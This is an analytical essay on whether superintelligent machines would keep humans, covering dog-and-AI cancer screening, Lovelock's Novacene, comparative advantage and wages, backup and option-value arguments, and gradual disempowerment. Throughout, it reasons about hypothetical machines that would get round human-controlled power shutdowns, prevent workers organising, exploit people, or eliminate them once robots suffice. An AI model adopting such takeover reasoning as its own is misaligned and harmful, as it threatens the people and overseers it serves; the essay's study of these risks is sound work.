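*Non-invasive multiple cancer screening using trained detection canines and artificial intelligence* (Half, Ovcharenko and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a system from the Israeli company SpotitEarly, which took part in the study. The 1,386 participants each breathed into a surgical mask for five minutes. Labradors sniffed the masks in groups of six, with up to two in each group from people with cancer. Each dog had learned to sit beside a sample that smelled of cancer. Cameras and sensors recorded the dogs, and software judged each sample from the dog's body language and whether it sat. Four dogs checked every sample,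 the majority decided, and another dog broke any tie. Nobody in the laboratory knew which samples came from cancer patients.

The dogs had trained on four types of cancer. The test caught 93.9 percent of these cancers (its sensitivity) and cleared 94.3 percent of people without cancer (its specificity). It also caught 63 of 77 cancers of other types.

Half and colleagues attribute much of the test's accuracy to the software. When they simulated a test that relied only on whether a single dog sat down, sensitivity fell to 64.4 percent, while specificity was 93.9 percent. But this comparison removes most of the dogs as well as the software. If four such dogs made independent mistakes and the laboratory flagged any sample at which at least two of them sat, sensitivity would be about 87 percent and specificity about 98 percent without any AI. Real dogs probably tend to miss the same samples,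 so the true figures would be lower, but the extra dogs may explain much of the improvement.

About a quarter of the participants had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. If 10,000 people took the test and 100 of them had cancer, it would detect about 94 of the cancers and wrongly flag about 564 healthy people, so only about one positive result in seven would be right. The study also left out people with benign tumours, who might be harder to classify.

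Electronic noses are the obvious competitor. They combine several gas sensors, each of which reacts to many chemicals, with software that recognises the overall pattern. *Sniffer Dogs Diagnose Lung Cancer by Recognition of Exhaled Gases* says that dogs can distinguish smells better than the best current technology. *Beyond Binary*, a review of organisms that detect cancer, gives this claim some indirect support. It lists a pilot study in which a neural network used to detect prostate cancer from a chemical analysis of urine achieved 71 percent sensitivity and 70 to 76 percent specificity.

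This is well below the dogs' results on breath, but the study doesn't settle whether dogs or machines are better. It had only about 50 samples, and it tested urine with a laboratory instrument rather than an electronic nose. Dogs supplied the labels used to train the network, which might replace them.

Dogs are also difficult to train, and their results vary widely. In *A Proof of Concept*, training took 16 months, and two of the four dogs dropped out after three months because they had made too little progress. The paper cites another study in which seven of ten dogs failed to reach the final stages. One early experiment with bladder cancer had a success rate of only 41 percent. *Breath by Breath*, a review of breath analysis, presents dogs as a biological benchmark but does not recommend them as diagnostic tools.

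A machine that needed a living sensor for smells might use worms rather than people. Thousands of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, can live in a dish. *Beyond Binary* lists a urine test for cancer based on how these worms move in response to smells. The test had 95.8 percent sensitivity and 95.0 percent specificity in 242 samples, though such tests still need larger trials.

People breed, train and feed the dogs, so for now using dogs also requires human work. But robots might eventually do this physical work, and SpotitEarly is already developing a system that changes the samples automatically. Machines that needed the dogs' sense of smell would then have a reason to keep the dogs, at most, but not their trainers.

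### Lovelock's cool planet

Lovelock was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which he developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis. It holds that living things regulate the Earth's environment and keep it habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), published when he was 99, he predicted that electronic beings would soon design and build themselves and become far more intelligent than people. He called them cyborgs, although they would contain no flesh.

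He thought people had no need to fear them, because both sides would depend on a cool planet. His argument, as it appears in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an adapted extract, and in a summary of the book, *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The sun gives out about 20 percent more heat than it did 3.5 billion years ago, enough to raise the Earth's surface to 50°C.
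2. Living things prevent this, largely by removing carbon dioxide from the air.
3. Cyborgs will live on Earth and, like people, will be unable to tolerate such heat.
4. They will therefore need people and the rest of organic life to go on regulating the climate.

Lovelock said that this would hold "initially at least". Later, he thought, cyborgs might see people much as people see plants, and cyborg scientists might exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants. He also wrote that organic life would never match the speed and sensitivity of cyborgs, so his account does not support the idea that machines would need human senses.

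### Do machines need a cool Earth?

Electronics can work in considerable heat. Manufacturers sell chips that run at 85°C, and some that run at 125°C. Heat makes cooling harder, but it only slightly raises the theoretical minimum energy for computing. The least energy a computer must use to erase one bit is proportional to absolute temperature, so warming from 15°C, roughly the Earth's present average, to 50°C would raise it by about 12 percent.

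Lovelock had a better reason for the limit than the heat tolerance of chips. He thought that if the Earth reached 47°C, further warming would soon become irreversible and leave the planet like Venus. Machines living here would have good reason to avoid that. But he also asked why they should stay on Earth, and machines that need neither air nor water could live in more places than people can.

Even if machines need a cool planet, they don't need people to cool it. Plants on land and in the oceans remove carbon dioxide, and living things helped regulate the climate for billions of years before people existed. People are currently warming the planet, and Lovelock himself once expected Gaia to "flick us aside" as a destructive species. A machine that cared only about the temperature would have good reason to protect forests and plankton and to stop people from burning coal. Getting rid of people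 would be one way to stop them. People could help build cooling equipment, but robots may replace them in that manual work.

Engineering could also take over some of the cooling. In *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, Powell reports Lovelock's suggestion that cyborgs might cover large areas of the Earth with mirrors. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about four extra watts per square metre, averaged over the whole Earth. If each square metre of mirror sent an extra 100 watts back into space on average, offsetting this would take mirrors over 4 percent of the planet, or about 20 million square kilometres, twice the area of the United States. Reflective particles high in the atmosphere would probably take far fewer resources, but forests don't have to be built, so a machine might well leave them alone for a long time.

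Lovelock did not expect this to last. According to Powell, he suggested that cyborgs might replace plants with electronic ones, such as trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen would then run low, which would kill people but might not harm machines and could even benefit them, since oxygen corrodes metal. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock wrote, and he did not expect the cyborgs to grieve for humanity.

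The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, who considers Gaia an important concept, told Powell that nobody knows how any of this will unfold. He said specific predictions about AI seem to depend on untested answers to questions about brains and consciousness. That is a fair criticism of Lovelock's timetable, but his case that machines would need people has a simpler weakness, which is that he credits people with work that plants and microbes do.

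A cautious machine might keep the biosphere as a backup even after building its own cooling system, because forests repair themselves and would keep growing if the equipment failed. It would have no such reason to keep people, who might interfere with the equipment.

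## Would machines keep people once they could do every job themselves?

Machines that could do every job better than people might still gain by leaving some work to people. The argument relies on comparative advantage. Whoever gives up the least of other goods to make something has a comparative advantage in making it.

### Eighteen seconds of machine time

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 1,000 reports or make 100 repairs, and a person can write one report or make half a repair.

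| | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in an hour | 1,000 | 1 |
| Repairs in an hour | 100 | ½ |
| Reports forgone for each repair | 10 | 2 |

The person is far slower at both jobs, but she gives up only two reports to make a repair, so her comparative advantage is in repairs. If she spends an hour making half a repair, she saves the AI 18 seconds, in which it can write five reports. She could have written only one report in that hour. Both sides therefore gain if she receives between one and five reports for her work.

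Her pay in dollars depends on the price of the AI's time. If anyone can rent as many AI hours as they like at a fixed price, nobody will pay her more for a repair than the AI would cost.

| Price of an AI hour | Cost of a report | Cost of a repair | Most the person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.2 cents | 2 cents | 1 cent |
| $2,000 | $2 | $20 | $10 |

She can find work at either price, and an hour's pay buys five reports in both cases, but the higher wage buys more of the things that AI has not made cheaper. She can probably feed herself on $10 an hour, but not on one cent an hour unless food has become about as cheap as reports. So comparative advantage means she can find work, but she can live on her pay only if machine time stays scarce or food becomes that cheap.

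The example also leaves out the time the AI would spend dealing with her. If it needs 20 seconds to explain the job or check her work, hiring her wastes its time. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, mention a common comparison in which people are to advanced machines as ants are to people. People have better things to do than carry crumbs, so in principle they could trade with ants. They rarely do, largely because they can't explain to an ant what they want.

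### The case for well-paid people

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's. He gives the textbook example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary because his time is worth more spent on deals. Computing power would be scarce, like the investor's time.

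In another example, Smith imagines a unit of compute that produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, compared with $200 for a human doctor. The same unit could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. If there is only one unit, it should do the engineering while the human sees the patient. He expects the human to be paid well, since a society with this much AI would be so rich that it could easily afford $2,000 for an appointment.

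But the result changes if companies can cheaply supply a second unit. The AI's appointment is worth $800 more than the human doctor's, so once an hour of compute costs less than $800, a patient gains more by paying for the AI than by seeing the doctor for free.

In response to the prospect of cheap compute, Smith argues that more AI makes society richer, and that a richer society bids more for AI's best uses. The cost of diverting AI to anything else would therefore never fall to zero. This is right, but the cost could still fall as low as one cent an hour.

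Smith also recognises a more serious danger. People don't need compute, but both they and AI need energy. If companies could turn energy into more and more AI, its owners might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. He thinks most governments would prevent this. He adds that chip-making has its own bottlenecks, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years.

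When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that such a future was possible. It would require limits on AI that don't also apply to people, and he now presents the essay as support for some legal restriction on the land and energy that data centres use. That may be sensible policy, but the law would then be protecting people whether or not machines needed them.

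*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, objects that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that break down far from the conditions it was designed for. One assumption that may fail is that each side has a fixed amount of labour. A company that finds its AI profitable can buy more chips to run more of it, whereas Portugal could not multiply its workforce when trade with England was profitable.

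### Wages in a fully automated economy

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies this question mathematically in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He discloses that he sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that computers can do any job with enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives energy production as a likely example. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, is supplementary.

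Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If all work is a bottleneck, total output approaches

Y = A(Q + L)

where Q is the amount of compute, L is the compute needed to replace all human labour, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. Workers together earn A × L, and their share of all income is L/(Q + L). For example, if L is 100 units and Q grows from 100 to 9,900, the workers' share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, although they earn the same amount as before.

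The share could fall much further. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then account for less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. The 10⁵⁴ estimate is speculative, but the share would be tiny even with far less computing power.

Restrepo explains why comparative advantage would not keep machines and people specialised in different work, as some people think it would. If machines wrote all the reports and people made all the repairs, the number of reports would keep growing while the number of repairs stayed the same. Machines would have to start making repairs too, and the cost of a repair by a machine would then set the price of a repair by a person.

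He thinks some supplementary work may stay with people indefinitely. In the model, people keep this work because they do it so cheaply that replacing them would waste compute. Fortune (2026) reported this as a claim that most human work isn't important enough to automate. Leaving this work to people could preserve many familiar jobs, but not high wages.

In the same model, if compute and labour are the only scarce resources, total wages never fall below what they were before machines could do every job. If they did, a representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The one-cent wage is consistent with this, since it still buys five reports. In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, and productivity keeps rising. Its equations imply that wages would keep rising too, though more slowly than total output.

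However, the guarantee covers only the total, so pay could still fall suddenly for workers in a newly automated job. It also fails if production needs anything else that is scarce, such as farmland, because the zone without AI would have to compete with the machines for it. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and wages and rents together would still rise, though people would benefit from rents only if they kept their land.

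### Horses, fields and property

Horses are the usual example of workers whose comparative advantage did not keep them employed. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite figures from the economic historian Gregory Clark, who found that the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed, let alone for breeding replacements.

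Smith also discusses horses, and says the decisive costs were city land for stables and the human effort of looking after them. Horses could not vote and owned nothing, and he thinks people are in a stronger position because governments would act to keep them alive.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. It compares different uses of a person's time but leaves out whether the land and sunlight that keep the person alive would produce more in some other use. His example is Europeans in the Americas, who could have traded peacefully with the people already living there but would not necessarily have gained more from trade than from taking the land.

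Suppose a woman earns $10 a day doing repairs for machines and lives on food from one field. Covered in solar panels, the field would earn $1,000 a day. If she rents the field, her landlord will make more money by evicting her. If she owns it, she can lease it for up to $1,000 a day and live very well, provided that somebody still sells food. If nobody enforces ownership, the machines can take the field without paying her or a landlord. Her skill at repairs is the same in each case, so what happens to her depends on who owns the field and whether ownership is enforced.

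Arguments from trade assume that machines will respect property, but if they do, people who own enough of it won't need wages. According to a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, the economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about what machines want and more about whether they obey the law. The survey compares humans to retirees. Younger people could together take the savings of the old but generally don't, and machines might similarly let humanity retire on a small part of the world's wealth. But young people have elderly relatives and expect to grow old themselves, whereas machines would not expect to become human, which weakens the comparison.

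Sotala and Yampolskiy also warn that the law might not protect people even if machines obeyed it. Much cleverer machines could leave people with almost nothing by talking them into one bad trade after another.

Machines might respect human property to protect their reputations. In 2023 the economist James Miller, the mathematician Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller wrote an open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity. They argued that seizing people's possessions would make other powerful machines trust it less, and that sparing people might reassure any aliens it met. Taking human property could hurt a machine's reputation with other machines if they saw people as members of the same market. But they might see people as outsiders, just as farmers who keep their contracts with one another still take honey from their bees.

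### People as a backup

A machine might keep people in reserve even if they had no useful work to do. Vernor Vinge gave an interviewer two reasons for keeping them. He suggested that humanity could rebuild civilisation if every machine disappeared, and he compared life to a tangled computer program, in which it is very hard to remove every dependency. Programmers meet this problem when they delete an old routine that seems to do nothing and something apparently unrelated stops working.

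A machine that had developed in a human economy might well depend on people in ways it hadn't noticed. For example, a technician might push a loose cable back into place every week without reporting it. This is a good reason not to remove everyone at once. But a careful machine could find these dependencies by running one factory at a time without people and seeing what broke. Each successful test would give it less reason to keep the remaining people.

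A backup is useful only if it restores what its owner wants to preserve. People who survived the loss of all machines would probably rebuild some kind of technological civilisation, but they would have no obvious reason to build machines with the same goals, and they would have a strong reason not to if the old machines had treated them badly.

Another proposal is that a machine would keep a small group of human caretakers who could repair and restart it after a disaster. People would be useful because they are vulnerable to different things than electronics are. A severe solar storm, for instance, could damage power grids and satellites without directly hurting anyone on the ground.

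But a machine would compare the caretakers with other kinds of insurance. Suppose, as an invented example, that its main system has a 100 in 100,000 chance of breaking down in a given century, and that the caretakers would manage to restart it one time in ten. They would cut the risk of permanent loss to 90 in 100,000. A sealed backup machine that worked 99 times in 100 would cut it to 1 in 100,000, provided that the same disaster didn't destroy both machines. The machine would have reason to keep caretakers for this purpose only if they were fairly good at the job or the alternatives were fairly bad. Restarting an advanced machine might require new chips, which the survivors would struggle to make without working factories.

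The caretakers' independence is also a problem for the machine, because people who are free to improvise could decide to leave it switched off. But if the machine made them obedient and contented, they might lose the resourcefulness that made them worth keeping.

People could also make a machine need them by keeping control of something it could not run without. For example, they could build its power supply to shut down unless people regularly renewed the machine's permission to operate. Like any temporary need, this would give people bargaining power only until the machine found a way round it, which a superintelligence would presumably do quickly.

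### The human baseline

In *How Humanity Might Co-Exist with Artificial Superintelligence*, the pseudonymous AuthorX1 (2015), a former engineer who now writes speculative fiction, proposes a more unusual kind of backup. A superintelligence that keeps improving itself would save a complete copy at each stage. If something went wrong, it could return to an earlier copy, much as a person might wipe an infected computer and reinstall the software.

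Restoring an earlier copy works well if the machine knows when the trouble started. But if a fault develops so slowly that the machine doesn't detect it for years, the latest copies probably contain it, and returning to a much older one would erase most of the machine's progress. Even the oldest copy might be faulty, in which case the machine could restore every copy in turn without fixing the problem.

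AuthorX1 suggests that, as a last resort, the machine could calibrate itself against living people. It would compare their responses to various situations with the predictions of its model of human behaviour, and adjust itself until the two agreed. AuthorX1 presents this as only one fictional possibility and expects readers to find it far-fetched.

The proposal is right that a machine needs something to check its memory against. People could serve this purpose because faults in the machine's software could not alter them. But observing people would reveal only faults that affected the machine's predictions about them. For example, watching their daily routines would not help if the machine had lost the ability to design a safe bridge.

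People also change, so a mismatch might mean that they had developed new habits and the machine was working perfectly. The physical world provides steadier references. A machine could check its physics by dropping a weight and its arithmetic by counting pebbles, and it could store copies of itself in a form that nothing can overwrite. It couldn't use any of these to detect a change in its goals, and it could use people for that only if its goals were originally theirs.

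### Keeping the option open

The 2023 letter to a future superintelligence has a better argument for keeping people in reserve, based on option value, the benefit of keeping open a choice that would be hard to reopen. The machine may have no use for people today, but it expects to learn a great deal. If it destroys humanity and later finds a use for it, it will have to recreate humanity, which would probably take a lot of resources. The letter therefore asks the machine to wait, or at least to make sure it can bring people back before it kills everyone.

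To gauge how strong this argument is, suppose a machine uses one unit of resources a year to keep humanity and would need 10,000 units to recreate it.

| Chance that the machine will need people | Cost of recreating them | Upkeep worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 units | 100 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 units | 1 year |
| 1 in 100 | 100 units | 1 year |

In the first row, keeping people saves an expected 100 units, enough to justify a century of upkeep. In the second, the machine has studied the matter and become more confident that it won't need them. In the third, it has found an easier way to recreate them. A machine that can easily bring people back loses little by destroying them, so the letter's argument would be weakened by its last request.

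Keeping people has option value only while the machine is uncertain whether they will be useful. One reader of the letter answered as a machine that wanted to fill the universe with squiggles. It would keep people in some form until it knew that they were no help in making squiggles. But working out its strategy would be its top priority, so people should not expect its doubts to protect them for long. This seems right, although "long" is vague. A machine might settle most practical questions in a year and remain uncertain for millennia about what it would meet in other galaxies.

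The argument also justifies keeping far fewer people than are alive now, since a few thousand, or perhaps just frozen cells and good records, would preserve most of the option's value.

### Almost never the most efficient solution

Yudkowsky and Soares reject all these proposals with one general argument in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They write that "happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem", and argue that a superintelligence will look for the most efficient way to get whatever it wants. Matter and energy can be arranged in a vast number of ways, and nobody designed the present human population to serve the machine's purpose, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if people were the best arrangement.

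In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in pods to generate heat and electricity. A power station would do this better, since people have to eat. Even if a machine's goals somehow required human beings, they would probably not require the ones alive today. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to farming chickens. Hens are still the cheapest source of eggs, but the hens of a thousand years ago laid poorly, so farmers bred better ones. Companies are already trying to make beef without cattle.

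Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that people who make these proposals start with a pleasant outcome, in which machines keep humanity, and then look for a reason machines would want it. This may explain why there are so many proposals, but it doesn't refute any of them.

The general argument is strong, but it compares people with the best possible alternative, which a machine may not yet have. A builder who needs a van this afternoon uses the one in the yard, even if a better one could be designed. People already live in every country, they can repair most things, and nobody has to build a factory to make them. Until there are enough robots, which could take years or decades, people may well be the most efficient way for a machine to solve many of its problems. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly describe a superintelligence that has already passed this stage.

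The argument also needs adjusting if keeping people takes almost no resources. Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's light, so a machine that could capture all the sun's light would give up only that fraction by leaving the Earth its share. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, although growing their food takes much more sunlight than this.

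Yudkowsky doesn't think machines would leave people their sunlight just because it is a tiny share of what the machines could have. He compares it to $77 of the $170 billion belonging to the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who won't hand over $77 just because he can afford it. He would need a reason. This is a good answer to people who think machines will spare the Earth simply because space is large, but it also means a very weak reason would be enough. A one-in-a-billion chance that people would one day double the machine's income would be worth about twice as much to it as their sunlight.

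The chance that people might be useful later gives a machine little reason to keep all of them. If 10,000 people in a space station offered nearly the same chance of a future benefit, the machine would gain very little by leaving sunlight for everyone else. It would also have to consider that people might build a rival machine. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing half its income this way would be a larger expected loss than the sunlight it gave up by keeping them.

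A machine with modest goals might never want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that AI companies won't be satisfied with machines like that. If one escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy machine might also build an energetic one to do its work. These are good reasons to expect that somebody will eventually build an ambitious machine unless governments prevent it, but they are weaker evidence about what any particular machine will want. Developers train AI on human writing and reward it for pleasing people, so its goals might be partly about people. It could then keep them even if they had no other use.

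## Would being useful to machines be good for people?

If machines did need something from people, whether this was good for people would depend on how many people the machines needed and for how long, how the machines treated them, and whether anyone could refuse. Some comparisons with other species are encouraging, and others are alarming.

### Wolves, monkeys and bees

Ethiopian wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys without attacking the young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists' leading explanation is that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents and the wolves keep other predators away. A relationship that benefits both species is called mutualism.

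Some optimists about AI find bees even more encouraging, because people are vastly more powerful than bees but protect them for the sake of pollination. A clever bee watching humans spread in 10,000 BC might have feared for its species, correctly judging people dangerous but not foreseeing that they would need bees. Optimists add that machines could talk to people, whereas people can't cooperate with ants mainly because they can't talk to them. They also argue that greater ability makes it easier to cooperate with people or avoid them, as well as to kill them. So they expect machines to treat people as species usually treat one another, and species rarely set out to destroy each other.

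This is too hopeful, because a count of relationships between living species leaves out those that have gone extinct. As people have become more capable, they have also driven more species to extinction, mostly without meaning to, by clearing land for other uses.

Mutualism is stable when both sides expect it to continue and can respond to a betrayal. Suppose that hunting beside the monkeys brings a wolf one extra rodent a day, that a young monkey is worth 20 rodents, and that the herd will drive away any wolf that takes one. A wolf that expects to stay for another 100 days would lose 100 rodents for a monkey worth 20. But once it has fewer than 20 days left, it does better by attacking. If the monkeys could foresee this, they would drive the wolf away sooner, which would give it a reason to attack even earlier.

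A machine that expected robots to replace people on a certain date would be in a similar position. It might stop treating people well some time before it stopped needing them.

Bees can do little to punish people, so their protection is that a hive can pollinate an orchard only if it is alive and free to fly. Even so, beekeepers take honey, choose which queens breed and sometimes clip a queen's wings so she can't leave with a swarm.

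### Farmed chickens

Yudkowsky and Soares are much less encouraging. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare useful humans to farmed chickens. Factory farms keep hens in very unpleasant conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Breeders have also produced meat chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk.

More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, so by survival alone they are a great success. But a farmer who cares only about profit will pay for a hen's comfort only if it brings in more than it costs. Suppose a caged hen costs $15 a year and lays 300 eggs, while a hen with room to roam costs $25 and lays 310. The roaming hen's eggs cost about eight cents each, compared with five for the caged hen's, so the farmer chooses the cage.

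Bees fare better than hens largely because they must fly freely to pollinate an orchard, while hens can lay eggs in cages. If people were useful to machines, the machines would have a reason to provide only the freedom and comfort that made people more useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some people press farms to treat chickens better, but those people want something besides cheap eggs. This pressure exists only if somebody with power cares about the chickens themselves. For example, the European Union banned the barest cages from 2012, after campaigns by people who objected to the hens' suffering. Optimists also cite Bengal cats, which no longer have to find their own food. But people keep these cats because they like them, so the example supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

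A machine that cared about people for their own sake might treat them well, but their safety would then depend mainly on its concern for them rather than on their usefulness. The comparison with chickens is also weaker because people, unlike hens, can negotiate by refusing to work until they get better treatment.

### When being needed gives people power

The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes the power people have because others depend on them. Truck drivers can halt an economy by striking, and a government can fall if the police stand back during a protest. People can "essentially, veto the political order" by withdrawing their contribution to it.

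This works only if the workers are hard to replace and can refuse to work, and they usually have to act together. Suppose a machine needs 900 technicians and 1,000 are available. It has 100 to spare, so it loses nothing unless at least 101 refuse at the same time. Because the machine needs the technicians as a group but can easily replace any one of them, a clever machine would try to keep them from organising, perhaps by offering some of them a better deal.

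Slavery shows that being needed may give people little protection. Slaveholders in the American South depended on the labour of enslaved people, but the law made it very hard for them to withhold it. Cato Unbound's *Acceptable Incrementalism* (2012) quotes Jeffrey Rogers Hummel on measures that supported slavery, including compulsory patrols, fugitive slave laws and bans on educating slaves. The patrols and fugitive slave laws made escape harder, and the bans on education presumably made it harder to organise.

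Hummel also points out that these laws made the rest of society share the cost of enforcement with slaveholders. Because coercion is expensive, even a cruel employer sometimes has a reason to bargain. A machine that could watch everyone cheaply would have less reason to bargain.

Employers can have a great deal of power over free workers too. According to Cetty's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that most people in liberal societies spend their working lives under a kind of autocratic rule they would never accept from a government. Most of these workers can at least resign, but people who worked for a machine that controlled every employer could not.

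### Random bits, judgement and physical work

People would probably fare worst as a source of random bits. To get a new 256-bit key every second, a machine would need about 260 people tapping at once, or 780 if they worked eight-hour shifts. They could do this while locked in cells. Refusing to tap would do little to stop the machine, because it could measure small variations in the timing of their heartbeats instead.

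A machine that relied on a person's judgement would have a better reason to treat her well, because exhausted or frightened people tend to judge badly. She could also resist by giving careless answers that looked like honest mistakes. The machine would have trouble catching her, since it would be asking about things it couldn't settle itself. It could include questions whose answers it already knew, or compare the answers of several judges who couldn't confer, but neither method would catch everything. Good judges would therefore have bargaining power, though a machine might need very few of them.

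People could also lose this power gradually. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that institutions will see human judgement as slow and expensive, and delegate more decisions to AI. People would then lose the skills they need to challenge those decisions. This is plausible but not inevitable, since an institution could keep its staff in practice, for example by having them decide some cases without AI.

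Physical work gives people the strongest bargaining position. An AI with few robots might need workers in many countries, and most of them would have to be healthy and free to move around. If it wanted a rare orchid, for example, it could build robots to search the forests or hire people to find the plants and dig them up. Those people could refuse. If enough workers refused at once, they could also stop repairs to the AI's own computers.

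This power would last only until robots could do the work. Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate that factories could go from 100,000 capable robots to a billion in about six to 17 years. Workers who wanted lasting protection would have to secure it before robots could replace them, in a form that would still hold once the machines no longer needed them. A machine's promise to treat them well might be worth very little once the machine had no reason to keep it.

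### Would observers leave people alone?

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that a machine studying humanity would avoid spoiling its data. If that is right, people might expect much better treatment. The machine then couldn't keep a few thousand people and dispose of everyone else, because that would interfere enormously with what it was studying.

The essay supports this with examples of human behaviour, such as protecting Nicobar islanders from outside contact and sterilising Mars probes. The probes are a good example, because microbes carried from Earth could ruin a search for life on Mars. But scientists would have less reason to take this precaution once they were sure that Mars was lifeless. The islanders are a weaker example, because people protect them largely out of concern for their lives and way of life, and the essay doesn't assume that a machine would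 share this concern.

Leaving people undisturbed also means not helping them. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied the course of untreated syphilis in about 400 Black men in Alabama. It withheld treatment even after penicillin had become the standard cure, because treating the men would have ended the study. A machine that needed data on undisturbed people would have a similar reason not to stop epidemics and wars.

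A machine with enough resources could also leave some people alone and force others into servitude. One of the essay's readers suggested it might have to choose between the two, but scientists often leave one group alone and experiment on others. If the machine kept one Earth undisturbed and altered 99 copies of it, each with the same population, 99 percent of people would be living in experiments.

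Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes a similar objection to Musk's hope that a curious AI would protect humanity. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, but this is rarely good for the flies. A curious machine might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations of the rest. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats, he adds, but they went back to less pleasant experiments once they had learned what happened.

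Alexander's examples are deliberately extreme, and a machine might well learn more from a flourishing society than from people in tanks. But its choice would depend on what information it needed, and people would have no good way to influence that choice, because the machine could still learn from studying them even if they all went on strike.

### Could survival be worse than extinction?

Some people worry that arguments from usefulness could make things worse. One reader of the 2023 letter to a future superintelligence feared that it might reduce the risk of extinction by increasing the risk of vast suffering, often called an s-risk. The letter gives a machine reasons to keep people alive but may give it no reason to make their lives worth living. The reader wasn't confident that the letter would change either risk much.

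The value of survival under these conditions depends on how likely a good outcome is and how bad a terrible one would be. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that a machine's need for people would prevent their extinction, and that they would then live either well or miserably. If misery is as bad as a good life is good, survival is better than extinction on average when a good life is more likely than misery. If misery is ten times as bad, a chance of misery above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, is enough to make survival worse than extinction on average.

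Even comfortable captivity might be hard to accept. *Living with AGI: How to Avoid Extinction* imagines an "Eden" in which an AGI removes all suffering and unmet needs but leaves people with no control over their lives. The AGI might also manage their reproduction, perhaps allowing some because suppressing the desire for children altogether could make people less stable. This would be much better than a factory farm. But the paper raises the question of whether a simulation of happy beings would do just as well if people no longer grew or thought for themselves. A machine that wanted only to have happy beings around might conclude that it would, and stop keeping people.

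However, a machine that used people as a means to something else would not usually aim to make them suffer. If pain made them less productive, it would have a reason to reduce the pain. It would also probably stop using people once it found a better substitute. The misery would therefore last only if the machine kept needing people, and the case for that is weak. Anyone who counts on machines permanently needing people to save humanity should take the risk of permanent exploitation just as seriously.

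### Governments that no longer need their citizens

People's usefulness may also protect them from one another. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't work without them. Citizens can influence a government directly by voting, but the government also needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

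A state that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights, even if it cares little about its people. Kulveit and colleagues give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies where investment in education helped bring about democracy within two generations. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse orders to shoot.

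AI could weaken all of these checks without anyone planning it. If a government got most of its revenue from AI companies, it would have less reason to keep its citizens productive. If machines did the work of the police and the army, fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order. A single company or country that kept people involved could lose out to competitors that didn't. *The Intelligence Curse* uses its title as a name for the result, in which powerful states and companies lose any incentive to care about ordinary people.

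Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman are nowhere near that poor. Those two countries suggest that a government can provide a decent standard of living to people whose taxes it doesn't need, while giving them little say in how it rules.

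The paper's practical advice to pass taxes on AI while governments still depend on their citizens makes more sense. Norway was already an established democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it remained one.

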